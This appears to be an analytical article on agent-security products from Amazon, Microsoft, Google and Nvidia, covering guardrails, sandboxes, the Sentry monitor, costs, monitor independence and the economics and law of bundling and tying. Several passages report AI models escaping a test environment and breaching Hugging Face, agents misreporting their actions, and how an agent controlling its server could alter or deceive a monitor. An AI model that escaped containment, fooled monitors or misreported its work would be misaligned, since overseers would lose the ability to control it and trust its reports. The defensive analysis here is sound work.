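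Microsoft introduced Agent 365 at its Ignite conference in November 2025. It gives administrators one place to list and manage a company's agents, including those built with other companies' tools. It connects the agents to Entra, Defender (Microsoft's threat detection service) and Purview (its data protection service). Agent 365 would help the shop's IT staff find an agent that somebody had set up without telling them, which a gateway rule cannot do.

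Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, supplies guardrails that developers can apply to the user's message, the agent's tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For example, a classifier applied to the tool call might flag a refund that is unrelated to the customer's complaint. Like any guardrail, the classifier can make mistakes, so it is a poor way to enforce an exact limit, such as a $100 cap on refunds.

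The shop would therefore put the limit in its own payment program or in Azure API Management, a gateway whose rules can read the contents of a request. It could also use the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package Microsoft released in April 2026. Dickson told CBINEWS that the toolkit acts as a gatekeeper in the same way as AgentCore Policy.

Google's design is closer to Amazon's. Its Agent Gateway, announced in April 2026, handles connections between agents, tools and models, and applies permissions based on the agent's identity. It can pass text to Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for sensitive data, malicious links, harmful content and attempts to manipulate the model. Developers can also call Model Armor directly, so it works with models on other clouds. A $100 limit would go in the payment program, or in a custom authorisation check that the gateway calls before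 forwarding the request.

To contain agents, Google offers Agent Sandbox on its Kubernetes service. It uses gVisor, an open-source program that handles most of an agent's system calls itself, so the agent has little direct contact with the server's kernel. Amazon's microVMs also limit this contact by giving each session a separate kernel. Agent Sandbox is an open-source Kubernetes project, so a company can also run it outside Google's cloud.

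| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where enforcement happens | AgentCore Gateway, with microVMs for containment | Entra when the agent requests access; Foundry around messages and tool calls | Agent Gateway and Model Armor, with Agent Sandbox for containment |
| Where the $100 limit goes | A Cedar rule at the gateway | API Management or the payment program | A custom check at the gateway or the payment program |
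| Agents hosted elsewhere | Yes, for calls that go through the gateway | Yes, if the company registers them | Yes, for traffic sent through the gateway or Model Armor |
| Models hosted elsewhere | Yes, through ApplyGuardrail | Yes, if developers send the text to Microsoft's content safety service | Yes, through Model Armor's interface |
| Who can read the logs | Staff with access to the customer's CloudWatch account | Administrators with access to the customer's Microsoft security and monitoring tools | Staff with access to the customer's Google Cloud logs |
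| How it charges | Per request, per unit of text and for computing time | Per user for Agent 365, or within a larger Microsoft 365 licence; by volume of text for content safety | By tokens screened for Model Armor; for computing used by the sandbox |

For the rows on outside agents and models, each provider can check only what a customer sends to it, not an action that takes another route. Using a guardrail with another company's model also means sending the text to a second company, and the shop may not want to share its customers' addresses that way.

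### A monthly bill on Amazon

Suppose the shop runs one refund agent that handles 50,000 cases a month. Each case lasts two minutes, during which the agent computes for 12 seconds and waits for the model and the tools the rest of the time. The agent uses one virtual processor and 2 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and makes five tool calls per case. The guardrail inspects 20 text units per case, each of up to 1,000 characters.

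The calculation below assumes that AWS still charges $0.15 per 1,000 text units for its guardrail content filters, the rate it set in December 2024. The other rates come from AWS's current price list, and the log volume is scaled from an example there.

| Item | Monthly quantity | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime, processor | 166.7 hours | $0.1276 per hour | $21.27 |
| Runtime, memory | 3,333 GB-hours | $0.0169 per GB-hour | $56.33 |
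| Gateway | 250,000 calls | $0.005 per 1,000 | $1.25 |
| Policy | 250,000 checks | $0.000025 each | $6.25 |
| Identity | Used through the gateway | Included | $0.00 |
| Guardrails | 1,000,000 text units | $0.15 per 1,000 | $150.00 |
| Logs | 2.5 GB of traces and 1.5 GB of events | $0.35 and $0.50 per GB | $1.63 |
| **Total** | | | **$236.73** |

That is about half a cent per case. Checking every tool call against the Cedar rules costs $6.25 a month, while using the guardrail to scan text for signs of an attack costs 24 times as much. The guardrail is the only item in the table that can detect a manipulative message, but a shop trying to save money would be tempted to cut it first.

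The guardrail's cost depends heavily on where the shop applies it. The agent's eight calls to the model contain about 30,000 tokens in total, or roughly 120 text units at four characters per token. Checking everything the model receives would raise the guardrail charge to about $900 a month, mostly for rechecking the same text. The shop would do better to check each new piece once, as it arrives.

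The table leaves out the cost of the model. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, with no discount for repeated text, 50,000 cases would cost $1,500 for input alone. The gateway, policy checks, guardrail and logs together cost $159, or about a tenth of that.

AWS also sells AgentCore Evaluations, which uses a model to score finished conversations. If each conversation contained 12,000 tokens and each score took 150 tokens, as in one of AWS's examples, scoring all 50,000 conversations would add $152.50. The scores could help the shop find bad decisions, but only after the money was gone.

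Microsoft instead charges by the number of users. Agent 365 launched in May 2026 at $15 each per month, so licences for twenty employees would cost $300 a month whether the agent handled 500 refunds or 50,000. The shop would pay separately for computing and models.

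## Vertical integration and the independence of the monitor

In Nvidia's full design, one company makes the processor that runs the agents, the sandbox around them, the monitor that watches them and the chip the monitor runs on. Economists call this vertical integration, which means that one company owns successive layers of a product. AWS is in a similar position with its Nitro hardware, microVMs and AgentCore.

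Integration means one company owns several layers, while bundling means selling them together at one price. A company can do either without the other. Nvidia owns OpenShell but gives it to people with AMD servers, while a PC maker that preinstalls another firm's antivirus is bundling something it does not own. In a partnership, separate owners agree to make their products work together. For example, IBM has connected its Agent Identity service and HashiCorp Vault, a store for passwords and keys, to OpenShell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026).

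Nvidia also agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, for about $13 billion (The Straits Times, *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry*, 2026). Many developers get their models from Hugging Face, so Nvidia would then own a main source of models as well as the chips that run them and the tools that restrain them.

### Three kinds of independence

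"Agent safety requires independent security controls," Nvidia wrote in its launch post. Whether Nvidia's own monitor qualifies depends on what "independent" means.

A monitor has technical independence if the agent cannot alter it. It has organisational independence if its owner has no stake in the agent or the agent's compute. It has failure independence from the sandbox if no single flaw disables both.

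Nvidia's comparison with web browsers concerns technical independence. Google's Chrome shows that without organisational independence, a browser maker can build an excellent sandbox and still be slower to restrict the things it profits from. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it on pages that Chrome displays. Chrome isolates malicious pages well, which is in Google's interest. Google said in 2020 that it would also phase out third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from site to site, but it later dropped the plan. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox already blocked most of these cookies by default. Competition regulators had objected to Google's plan, so advertising revenue may not be the whole explanation.

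Sentry has strong technical independence, at least in theory, but no organisational independence, because Nvidia earns more when customers run more agents. Its failure independence is harder to judge, and strongly affects how much protection a second layer adds.

Suppose the sandbox and the monitor each miss 1 escape attempt in 100. If their misses are unrelated, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. Reliability engineers adjust this figure for shared flaws with the "beta factor", the fraction of failures that have a common cause. If each layer misses a fraction *p* of attempts, and a fraction *β* of those misses come from a shared flaw, the chance that both miss is roughly:

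*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, both layers fail in 0.108% of attempts, or about 1 in 930. Two layers that share a tenth of their weaknesses are nearly eleven times as likely to fail together as two that share none. Even a *β* of 1% roughly doubles the risk.

Nvidia's two layers both use the rule engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). A bug in OPA could let a forbidden request through both layers, as could a badly written rule copied from one to the other. Buying the monitor from another vendor would not necessarily remove the problem, because OPA is an open-source project that many companies use.

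Separate suppliers can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

### Does the monitor have to come from the chip maker?

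The argument for an integrated monitor has three premises: agents can tamper with software on the machine they run on, a separate processor on the only network path is harder for them to reach, and the company that makes this processor is best placed to build the monitor.

The evidence for tampering by the most capable agents is good. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, and human intruders with administrator rights have been switching off antivirus programs for years. Nvidia adds that some of this year's agents misreported what they had done, which is a reason to keep records out of their reach as well. The shop's refund agent is much less likely to attack its own server, so this premise matters most to AI labs and to companies that give agents wide access to code and servers.

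A separate processor is also harder for the agent to reach. Arm, which licenses processor designs to Nvidia, says that using one keeps the controls independent of the system running the agent. But BlueField-4 runs complicated software of its own, which has to read whatever the agent sends, and a flaw in that software could give the agent access to the processor.

An agent might also deceive a monitor that it cannot alter. Sentry identifies running programs by reading the server's memory, and an agent that controls the operating system's kernel can rearrange that memory. In 2010 Sina Bahram and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on tools that inspected virtual machines from outside, and the tools then misreported what the machines were doing. Nvidia may have good defences against this, but it does not appear to have published tests of them.

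The premise about the chip maker is the weakest. A security company could put an ordinary separate machine between the agents' servers and the model, as firewall makers have done with office networks for decades. An agent that took over its own server would still be outside that machine. The machine would add some delay and could not read the server's memory, which requires hardware attached to the server. But both Nvidia and AMD make such hardware, called DPUs, and AWS designs its own equivalent.

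Independent companies can also write software for Nvidia's chip. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) describes BlueField and Nvidia's related security products as platforms for Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, Fortinet and others. Nvidia's DOCA toolkit has included a library, App Shield, that lets outside developers' programs inspect a server's memory from the DPU. A monitor from one of these companies could therefore have the same technical independence as Sentry, and the company would be selling protection rather than compute.

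Nvidia would keep some advantages. It knows about its future chips before anyone else, and it can test the whole system together. Having one company responsible also has some merit. In the Irregular cases, the labs were relying on a barrier they did not run. A small security team might reasonably prefer to have one supplier to call.

These advantages support having Nvidia build the chip and publish good interfaces to it, but they are a weaker argument for having Nvidia write the monitor. However, an outside company that wrote the monitor would depend on Nvidia for those interfaces while competing with Sentry.

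| Arrangement | Could an agent that controls the server alter the monitor? | Does the monitor's owner sell the compute? | What might defeat sandbox and monitor together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell alone, on Nvidia servers | Yes | Yes | A flaw that gives the agent the whole server |
| OpenShell, with Sentry on BlueField-4 | Not without also breaking into BlueField-4 | Yes | A flaw in OPA, a bad rule in both layers, or related mistakes by Nvidia |
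| OpenShell, with an independent company's monitor on BlueField-4 | Not without also breaking into BlueField-4 | No | Shared components, shared rules, or related flaws in OpenShell and BlueField |
| OpenShell, with an independent company's gateway on a separate machine | Not without also breaking into the gateway | No | Shared components or rules |

### One supplier's flaw in every layer

In September 2003, weeks after the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers around the world, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that because nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, one flaw could bring most of them down at once, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. They also argued that Microsoft had tightly integrated its applications with its operating system, partly to make it hard for users to leave, and that the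 resulting complexity made flaws more likely.

Both sides had commercial interests. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the paper. Geer worked for a consultancy whose clients included Microsoft, and his employment there ended almost immediately after publication.

Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, thought the argument badly overstated. In 2010 Bruce Schneier, one of the paper's seven authors, conceded that running several systems costs more because staff must understand each of them, and that two or three suppliers provide very little variety compared with a natural population. He also accepted that a mixed network can be less secure, because an intruder may need to break only its weakest part.

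How far the weakest-part objection applies to agents depends on how the parts are arranged. If half of a shop's servers run one operating system and half run another, an intruder can attack the weaker one. But if a sandbox surrounds the agent and a monitor watches from outside, the agent has to get past both. Variety helps in this case, as long as the monitor doesn't open a new way in. Flaws in a monitor that decrypts traffic and reads memory are dangerous whoever makes it, and independent ownership does not guarantee quality, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024.

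Nvidia has already had a flaw of the kind that worried Geer. In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs inside software containers use Nvidia GPUs. The flaw could let a program escape its container. Kerravala writes that such a flaw becomes a risk to the whole industry because Nvidia's code sits under nearly every AI workload.

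The Wiz finding supports putting the monitor on a separate processor. It is also a reason for caution about buying everything from Nvidia, which made a serious mistake in software meant to keep programs contained. A customer who uses Nvidia's sandbox, monitor and chip relies on Nvidia not to make related mistakes in all three.

Nvidia has made much the same argument about other companies. Its July 2026 statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, urged critical industries to build their defences across a "multi-vendor ecosystem" and avoid "single points of failure". Nvidia was warning against dependence on a few closed AI models, but its reasoning applies equally to dependence on one company's chips and monitors.

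### The claim about the Hugging Face breach

At the September launch, Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice-president of enterprise AI, told reporters that "from what we know", the new platform "could have stopped the breach" of Hugging Face if leading labs had been using it early on to evaluate their models. Some of this caution is missing from *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face* (Nellis, 2026), which reported Nvidia as saying that the tools "would have stopped" the hack.

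The weaker claim is plausible because OpenShell blocks any connection that no rule permits, and the agents needed an outside connection to reach Hugging Face. But OpenAI already had a barrier for this purpose, and its models got past it. Whether OpenShell would have done better depends on which internal services the policy let the agents use, whether those services had flaws, and whether anyone had switched the inspection of individual requests from its default audit mode to blocking.

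In a hacking test, an agent doing its assigned task would have been hard for Sentry's classifiers to distinguish from an attacker. A classifier strict enough to block all hacking would have stopped the test, and a more tolerant one would have had to distinguish practice targets from real companies. An accurate written list of permitted targets could have made that distinction possible.

Automatic quarantine might have ended the June run that OpenAI's staff let continue, but OpenAI would have had to turn it on for a test in which false alarms were likely. The Straits Times reported that Boitano, when asked whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor their training runs, referred reporters to the companies.

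Nvidia could test its claim fairly directly by fixing the platform's settings in advance, running comparable models on the same hacking challenge and publishing how many got out. Owning Hugging Face would help, because it has records of the attack. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published any such test. Without one, the claim that the platform "could have stopped" the breach is nearly unfalsifiable, since almost any firewall could have stopped it with the right settings.

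### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia founded on 27 July 2026, is one possible check on vendors. Its members develop and share open security tools for agents. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at the launch, with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI absent. By 11 August the alliance had more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

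OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined the alliance on 2 September, when Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had stayed out because he was concerned that people would turn open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) into weapons. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for all models instead.

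The handover to the Linux Foundation addressed the criticism that one company largely directed the alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found this "a little troubling" and expected neutral governance to make it easier for others to contribute. Neutral governance should also make it harder for Nvidia to steer the alliance's standards towards its own products. But the Linux Foundation depends heavily on technology companies for its money, and neutral management of a group of vendors does not provide outside scrutiny of what they sell.

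The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* sets a useful standard for openness by calling for the parts of an agent system that enforce rules to be as "open, testable, and auditable" as the model. OpenShell largely meets this standard, but on present evidence Sentry does not.

The alliance's most relevant project is a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* lists independent governance among the draft's principles.

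According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), SAFE's investigators would look beyond the model and ask whether a cloud, testing or tool supplier had undermined a control that others relied on, roughly as happened in the Irregular cases. They could then recommend measures such as blocking network access by default and having the isolation checked independently. This process might expose a failure in a vendor's sandbox.

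But it would do so only after the event, and only among companies that took part. The labs behind most of this year's known incidents were not among the alliance's early members. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that these labs needed to be involved and that the industry needed agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, saw many such initiatives as attempts to set standards before governments do.

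### Robot inspections, antivirus tests and credit ratings

Nvidia already accepts outside checks in robotics. Its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab examines robots and vehicles that use Nvidia's safety system. Announcing Halos for Robotics in June, Nvidia (2026) said that the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body that assesses laboratories and inspectors, had accredited the lab. The lab prepares manufacturers for certification, but separate bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions make the final decision. Agility, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses, will use the lab to check its software against standards including IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

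Nvidia has an interest in its partners passing inspection, because they build their robots around its chips. Accreditation and outside certification limit the harm this can do. TÜV Rheinland is also inspecting Nvidia's own robot computer and safety software for readiness. Nvidia has announced nothing comparable for OpenShell or Sentry. One obstacle is that there is no settled standard for containing an AI agent, whereas robot makers have long-standing standards for detecting a person and stopping a machine.

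Antivirus testing may be a closer model. Laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria test many products against the same recent malware several times a year. They count how much malware each product misses and how many harmless files it blocks. Vendors pay for much of this work, so the laboratories are not fully independent. But the tests are frequent and several laboratories run them, so an inflated result is fairly easy to expose.

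Vendors have still tried to game independent antivirus tests. In 2015 AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products that used a detection engine switched off in the versions most of its customers had. The laboratories withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year. An outside test of OpenShell should therefore use the settings that customers run, including audit mode if they leave it on.

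Until the early 1970s, credit rating agencies generally charged investors for bond ratings, but then they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In 2012, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

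Lenient ratings could also go unnoticed for years, until borrowers ran into trouble. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

Who pays seems to matter less when mistakes are discovered quickly. A laboratory can repeat common escape attempts cheaply, so tests of these could work like antivirus tests. Rare escapes by very capable agents are more like mortgage defaults, because a poor monitor could look safe for a long time. If a monitor stopped all of 300 independent attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would cover only the kinds of attempt the laboratory had thought of.

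No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of how well OpenShell, Sentry or the cloud providers' controls contain agents. Researchers such as those at Wiz have found individual flaws in vendors' software, but a buyer cannot learn from these how often a product fails or which one fails least. Anyone could test OpenShell, but testing Sentry would require access to a BlueField-4 system.

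## Bundling and tying

Without test results to compare, many buyers will probably use whichever safety tool comes with their compute. Vendors can combine the two in several ways, some of which leave the customer much more choice than others.

In pure bundling, customers can get two products only as a package. In mixed bundling, the seller also offers them separately. Tying means making one product available, or fully usable, only to those who take another. A contractual tie is set by the terms of sale. For example, a cloud provider might rent scarce GPUs only to customers who agree to use its guardrails. A technical tie is built into the design, as when a monitor runs only on its maker's chip. The categories overlap, since a chip fixed inside a server is both a pure bundle and a technical tie.

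None of the vendors described so far appears to impose a contractual tie on its safety tools. Their other arrangements vary:

| Product | Arrangement | What else must the customer take? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Separate and free | Nothing |
| NemoClaw | Mixed bundle of OpenShell and Nemotron models, free | Nothing, since both parts are available alone |
| Sentry | Technical tie | A BlueField-4 chip |
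| Vera Rubin systems | Pure bundle and technical tie | A BlueField-4 chip |
| AgentCore Policy | Technical tie | AgentCore Gateway |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Separate | An AWS account, but not an AWS-hosted model |
| Agent 365 | Mixed bundle | Nothing, though a larger Microsoft 365 licence includes it |
| Model Armor | Separate | A Google Cloud account, but not a Google model |

NemoClaw is a mild form of bundling because its agents can also use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026).

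Ties cause the most concern when customers who can hardly do without one product must also take another that they could have bought elsewhere. Few customers would buy a server just to get Sentry, but many feel they need Nvidia's AI processors, so the tie between Vera Rubin systems and BlueField-4 could matter most.

### Ordinary reasons to combine products

Most bundling has nothing to do with monopoly. *Why Do Firms Bundle and Tie?* (Evans and Salinger, 2005) gives the examples of left and right shoes, the sections of a newspaper, and cars with radios, which companies bundle even in competitive markets. Evans and Salinger attribute this to costs, since it is often cheaper to make and sell one combination than several. Microsoft, which faced tying cases of its own, funded their research, though everyday examples like shoes are hard to dispute.

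The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of optional features. A server with ten optional security features has 1,024 possible configurations, any of which might have a fault that the others lack. Salinger (2023) notes in *Product Offering Complexity* that companies with several products cannot in practice offer every combination. Bundling also saves customers the work of connecting products themselves. A lab that connects one company's sandbox to another's monitor might leave a gap between them.

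Building in a safety tool also protects customers who would not have chosen one. This matters for agents because their victims are often outsiders, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's models escaped. Suppose a monitor costs 12 to supply, is worth 10 to the customer and prevents harm worth 20 to other people. No customer would pay 12 for it, even though using it would produce a net benefit of 18. A vendor could build it into every server, but customers would pay at most 10 more per server, so the vendor would lose at least 2 on each unless building it in lowered the cost.

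The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot found another advantage in 1838, which is that one company selling two products that customers use together can charge less in total and earn more than two separate companies would. Suppose customers need both compute and a monitor, and buy 120 − *P* units when the two together cost *P*. Suppose also that neither costs anything to produce. One company selling both would charge 60 in total, sell 60 units and earn 3,600. Two separate companies, each choosing its most profitable price given the other's, would charge 40 each. Customers would then pay 80 and buy only 40 units, and the companies would earn 3,200 between them. The separate companies charge more because neither has a reason to consider the sales the other loses when it raises its price, while a single owner would bear that loss itself.

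Cournot's result supports one company owning both products, but the company does not have to tie them. The argument is also weak where competition already keeps monitors cheap.

### The argument that tying gains nothing

Courts long feared that a company with one monopoly could use tying to gain a second monopoly and a second monopoly profit. From the 1950s, lawyers and economists influenced by Aaron Director at the University of Chicago argued that there was only one monopoly profit to earn.

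Suppose a compute vendor and an independent company both make containment tools, and there are 100 customers. Eighty of them can use only the vendor's compute, which is worth 100 a year to each. The vendor's tool adds 10 to that value, and the independent company's tool adds 15. Extra copies of either tool cost nothing to make.

If the vendor sells its compute and tool separately, competition pushes the price of its tool down to zero. The independent can charge 5, because its tool is worth 5 more than the free one. The vendor can charge 110 for compute, since any customer can add a free tool worth 10. If the vendor instead sells its compute and tool only as a package, the package is worth 110 to each customer, so the vendor again earns 110 and gains nothing from tying.

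Tying might even cost the vendor money. If it sold compute separately, it could try charging 112. The independent seller would then have to cut its price to 3 or lose the sale, so the vendor would collect part of the value of a tool it did not make.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an older version of this argument from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A computer maker can force customers to buy its punch cards at ten times the market price, but they will reduce what they pay for the computer by the amount of the overcharge. By 1978 another legal scholar, Robert Bork, thought critics had "thoroughly and repeatedly demolished" the theory of the second monopoly.

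### When tying drives out a rival

Whinston (1990) pointed out that this argument assumed the market for the tied product was fully competitive, with no advantage to size, so a tie could not change which companies competed in it. Size is an advantage in security software, because an independent vendor has to pay its researchers and engineers whether it has ten customers or ten thousand.

If the independent in the example has a fixed cost of 400 a year, tying can drive it out of the market. The other 20 customers run their agents on someone else's compute, and they value the vendor's containment tool at 10 and the independent's at 15. Without a tie, the independent sells to all 100 customers at 5 each, earning 500 in revenue and 100 in profit. If the vendor ties, the independent loses the 80 customers who use the vendor's compute. Even if it could charge the remaining 20 the full 15, its revenue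 would be only 300, less than its fixed cost, so it leaves the market. The vendor can then sell its own tool to those 20 customers for 10 each, which brings in another 200.

| | Without the tie | With the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Independent's profit | 100 | 0 |
| Customers' benefit beyond what they pay | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 9,100 | 9,000 |

The vendor gains 200 from the tie, and everyone else loses 300. Whinston found that customers usually lose when a tie drives out a rival, but that society as a whole can gain or lose, partly because it no longer bears the rival's fixed costs.

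All the extra profit comes from the 20 customers who do not use the vendor's compute. Without them, the vendor would have no reason to drive out the independent, whose better tool makes the compute more attractive. Whinston found another motive where customers have an inferior substitute for the vendor's main product. The substitute limits what the vendor can charge for compute, so the vendor may be unable to collect the value that a better tool adds. It may then prefer no rival in tools. Nvidia could be in this position if customers regard AMD's chips as a usable but poorer alternative.

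The plan also depends on whether the independent believes the tie will last. Suppose one of the 80 customers would rather go without compute than accept the vendor's tool. Tying would then cost the vendor 110 a year while the independent remained, but would make it 90 a year better off once the independent left. An independent that expected the vendor to back down might accept losses and wait.

A vendor can quickly drop a tie that exists only in its pricing, so waiting may be sensible in that case, but removing a tie built into a chip takes a new design and possibly years. Whinston gives the example of IBM, which critics accused of building more memory into its central processors to shut out companies that sold add-on memory. Nvidia's decision to put BlueField-4 into Vera Rubin is similarly hard to reverse, whatever the reasons for it.

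*Tying with Network Effects*, a later paper by Whinston and two colleagues, describes how tying can be profitable even when the vendor could reverse it and the rival survives, provided that the tied product becomes more useful as more people use it. Monitors may have this property, because a company that observes attacks on many customers can learn to recognise them sooner.

### Rivals that might grow

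The independent in the example would never have competed with the vendor in compute. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, study a monopolist that uses tying to protect its main product from a future competitor. Suppose a start-up needs 900 to develop a monitoring chip now and a server processor later. It expects to earn 300 from the monitor in the first few years and 700 from both products after that, so the plan is worthwhile. If a tie deprives it of the first 300, the remaining 700 is less than the 900 it needs, so it never starts.

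The US government had a similar theory of why Microsoft tied its browser to Windows. It argued that a popular rival browser could have become a platform for other programs and made Windows less necessary. For a chip maker, the equivalent threat would be safety software that worked equally well on anyone's chips, since customers could then change chips without rewriting their rules. OpenShell itself partly fits that description, which would be surprising if the company behind it were trying to prevent such software.

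*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) considers a company that is strong in two products and faces a newcomer with only one. Suppose the values customers place on an agent monitor are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the values they place on a data protection tool are spread the same way but independently. A company selling them separately would charge 50 for each. A newcomer with an equally good monitor could charge just under 50, sell to half the customers and earn about 25 per potential customer.

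Now suppose the established company sells the two products only as a package, for 100. Customers who value the data tool highly buy the package, so the newcomer has to rely on those who mainly want a monitor. The newcomer's best price is about 33, which earns it only about 15 per potential customer, so it stays out of the market if it needs 20 to cover its costs.

In Nalebuff's theory, selling products as a package costs the established company very little. If nobody enters the market, it earns 50 per potential customer with or without the package. If a newcomer enters, it earns about 28 with the package and 25 without it, so it has no reason to drop the package. The theory fits a company with many security products, such as Microsoft, better than it fits Nvidia.

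### What Nvidia gains from giving OpenShell away

OpenShell is hard to explain as an attempt to exclude anyone. Customers do not have to buy a chip to get it, and its licence lets anyone copy it. If Nvidia started charging for new versions or dropped support for AMD servers, another company could keep developing the existing code. The vendor in the 100-customer example profited from exclusion by charging the last 20 customers 10 each, which it could not have done if they had been free to copy its tool.

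A simpler explanation is that OpenShell is a cheap complement, a product that increases demand for a more expensive one. Suppose the vendor in the example improves its free tool so that it adds 14 instead of 10. The vendor can then charge 114 for compute, and its revenue from the 80 customers rises by 320. The independent's tool is now only 1 better than the free one, so the independent can earn at most 100 and leaves.

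This time the other 20 customers gain, because they now get a benefit of 14 for free instead of 10 after paying the independent. The independent goes out of business in both versions of the example, so a rival's exit is poor evidence that a tie is unfair.

A large chip maker can recover the cost of a free complement through a very small increase in hardware sales. Suppose the company sells $200 billion of hardware a year and keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar after production costs. A free tool that costs $100 million a year pays for itself if it raises annual sales by about $143 million, or 0.07%.

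Nvidia's marketing fits this explanation. In March the company presented its support for OpenClaw as a way to make agents easier to build and run on its own systems. TechInformed reported that Nvidia was offering NemoClaw for systems including its RTX PCs and DGX desktop machines.

Nvidia also makes money when other companies sell protection. CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI have all run agent safety models on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX hardware, according to its December release. If a better monitor from one of them persuades a company to run more agents, Nvidia can sell chips for both the agents and the monitor, so it has a reason to keep these companies in business.

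Free software can still discourage competitors. A start-up whose only product is a sandbox will struggle to charge for it when Nvidia's is free. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, asked whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. It could become more of a product launch over time if Nvidia keeps the basic sandbox free but puts its best new features into Sentry.

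The case that bundling forecloses rivals, meaning that it denies them the customers or access they need to compete, is stronger for hardware because each chip, unlike a copy of software, costs money to make. Suppose the monitoring chip built into a server costs 6 to make and is worth 10 to the customer, while a rival's chip costs 8 and is worth 15. If customers could choose between them, the rival's would be the better buy, with a net value of 7 against 4. But customers who already have the built-in chip will pay at most 5 extra for the rival's, which is less than it costs to make. The rival therefore never makes it, which is a net loss unless building in the original chip saves at least 3.

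BlueField-4 could have this effect on other makers of DPUs, even if Nvidia included it purely for security. As it gains functions, customers have less reason to pay for another chip. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA adds security features to Vera BlueField-4 STX* that Nvidia had added controls on agents' access to files and a way to isolate their network traffic.

Independent software companies are in a better position because they can write monitors for BlueField. Nvidia could still put them at a disadvantage without a formal tie, by giving its own Sentry developers better access to a server's memory or earlier notice of changes. There is no public evidence that it has done so. So far, OpenShell looks like a cheap complement, while the built-in chip may be both a complement and a barrier to rivals.

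### Tying law in the United States and the European Union

In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984), the leading American case on tying, an anaesthetist challenged a hospital near New Orleans that required its surgical patients to use a single firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court kept its rule that a tie is illegal without further proof of harm if the two products are separate, the seller has market power in the main one and forces customers to take the other, and the tie affects a substantial amount of trade.

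The Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as separate products because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist. The hospital still won because 70% of patients in the parish went elsewhere, so it did not have enough market power to force its anaesthesia service on patients.

Four of the nine justices wanted to abandon the automatic rule. Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for them, argued that a seller gains no extra power by tying a product that people can use only with its main product. Whinston disagreed in a footnote, pointing out that the seller may gain if the tied product also works with other companies' versions of the main product, as many containment tools do.

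OpenShell would easily pass the *Jefferson Parish* test, because Nvidia does not force anyone to take it. AWS has roughly 30% of the world's cloud market by most estimates, about the same as the hospital's share of patients in that case, so the automatic rule probably would not apply to a tie between its services. Vera Rubin is a harder case, because Nvidia has considerable power in the market for AI processors. A court would have to decide whether a DPU inside a server is a separate product. Companies buy DPUs on their own, which suggests that it is.

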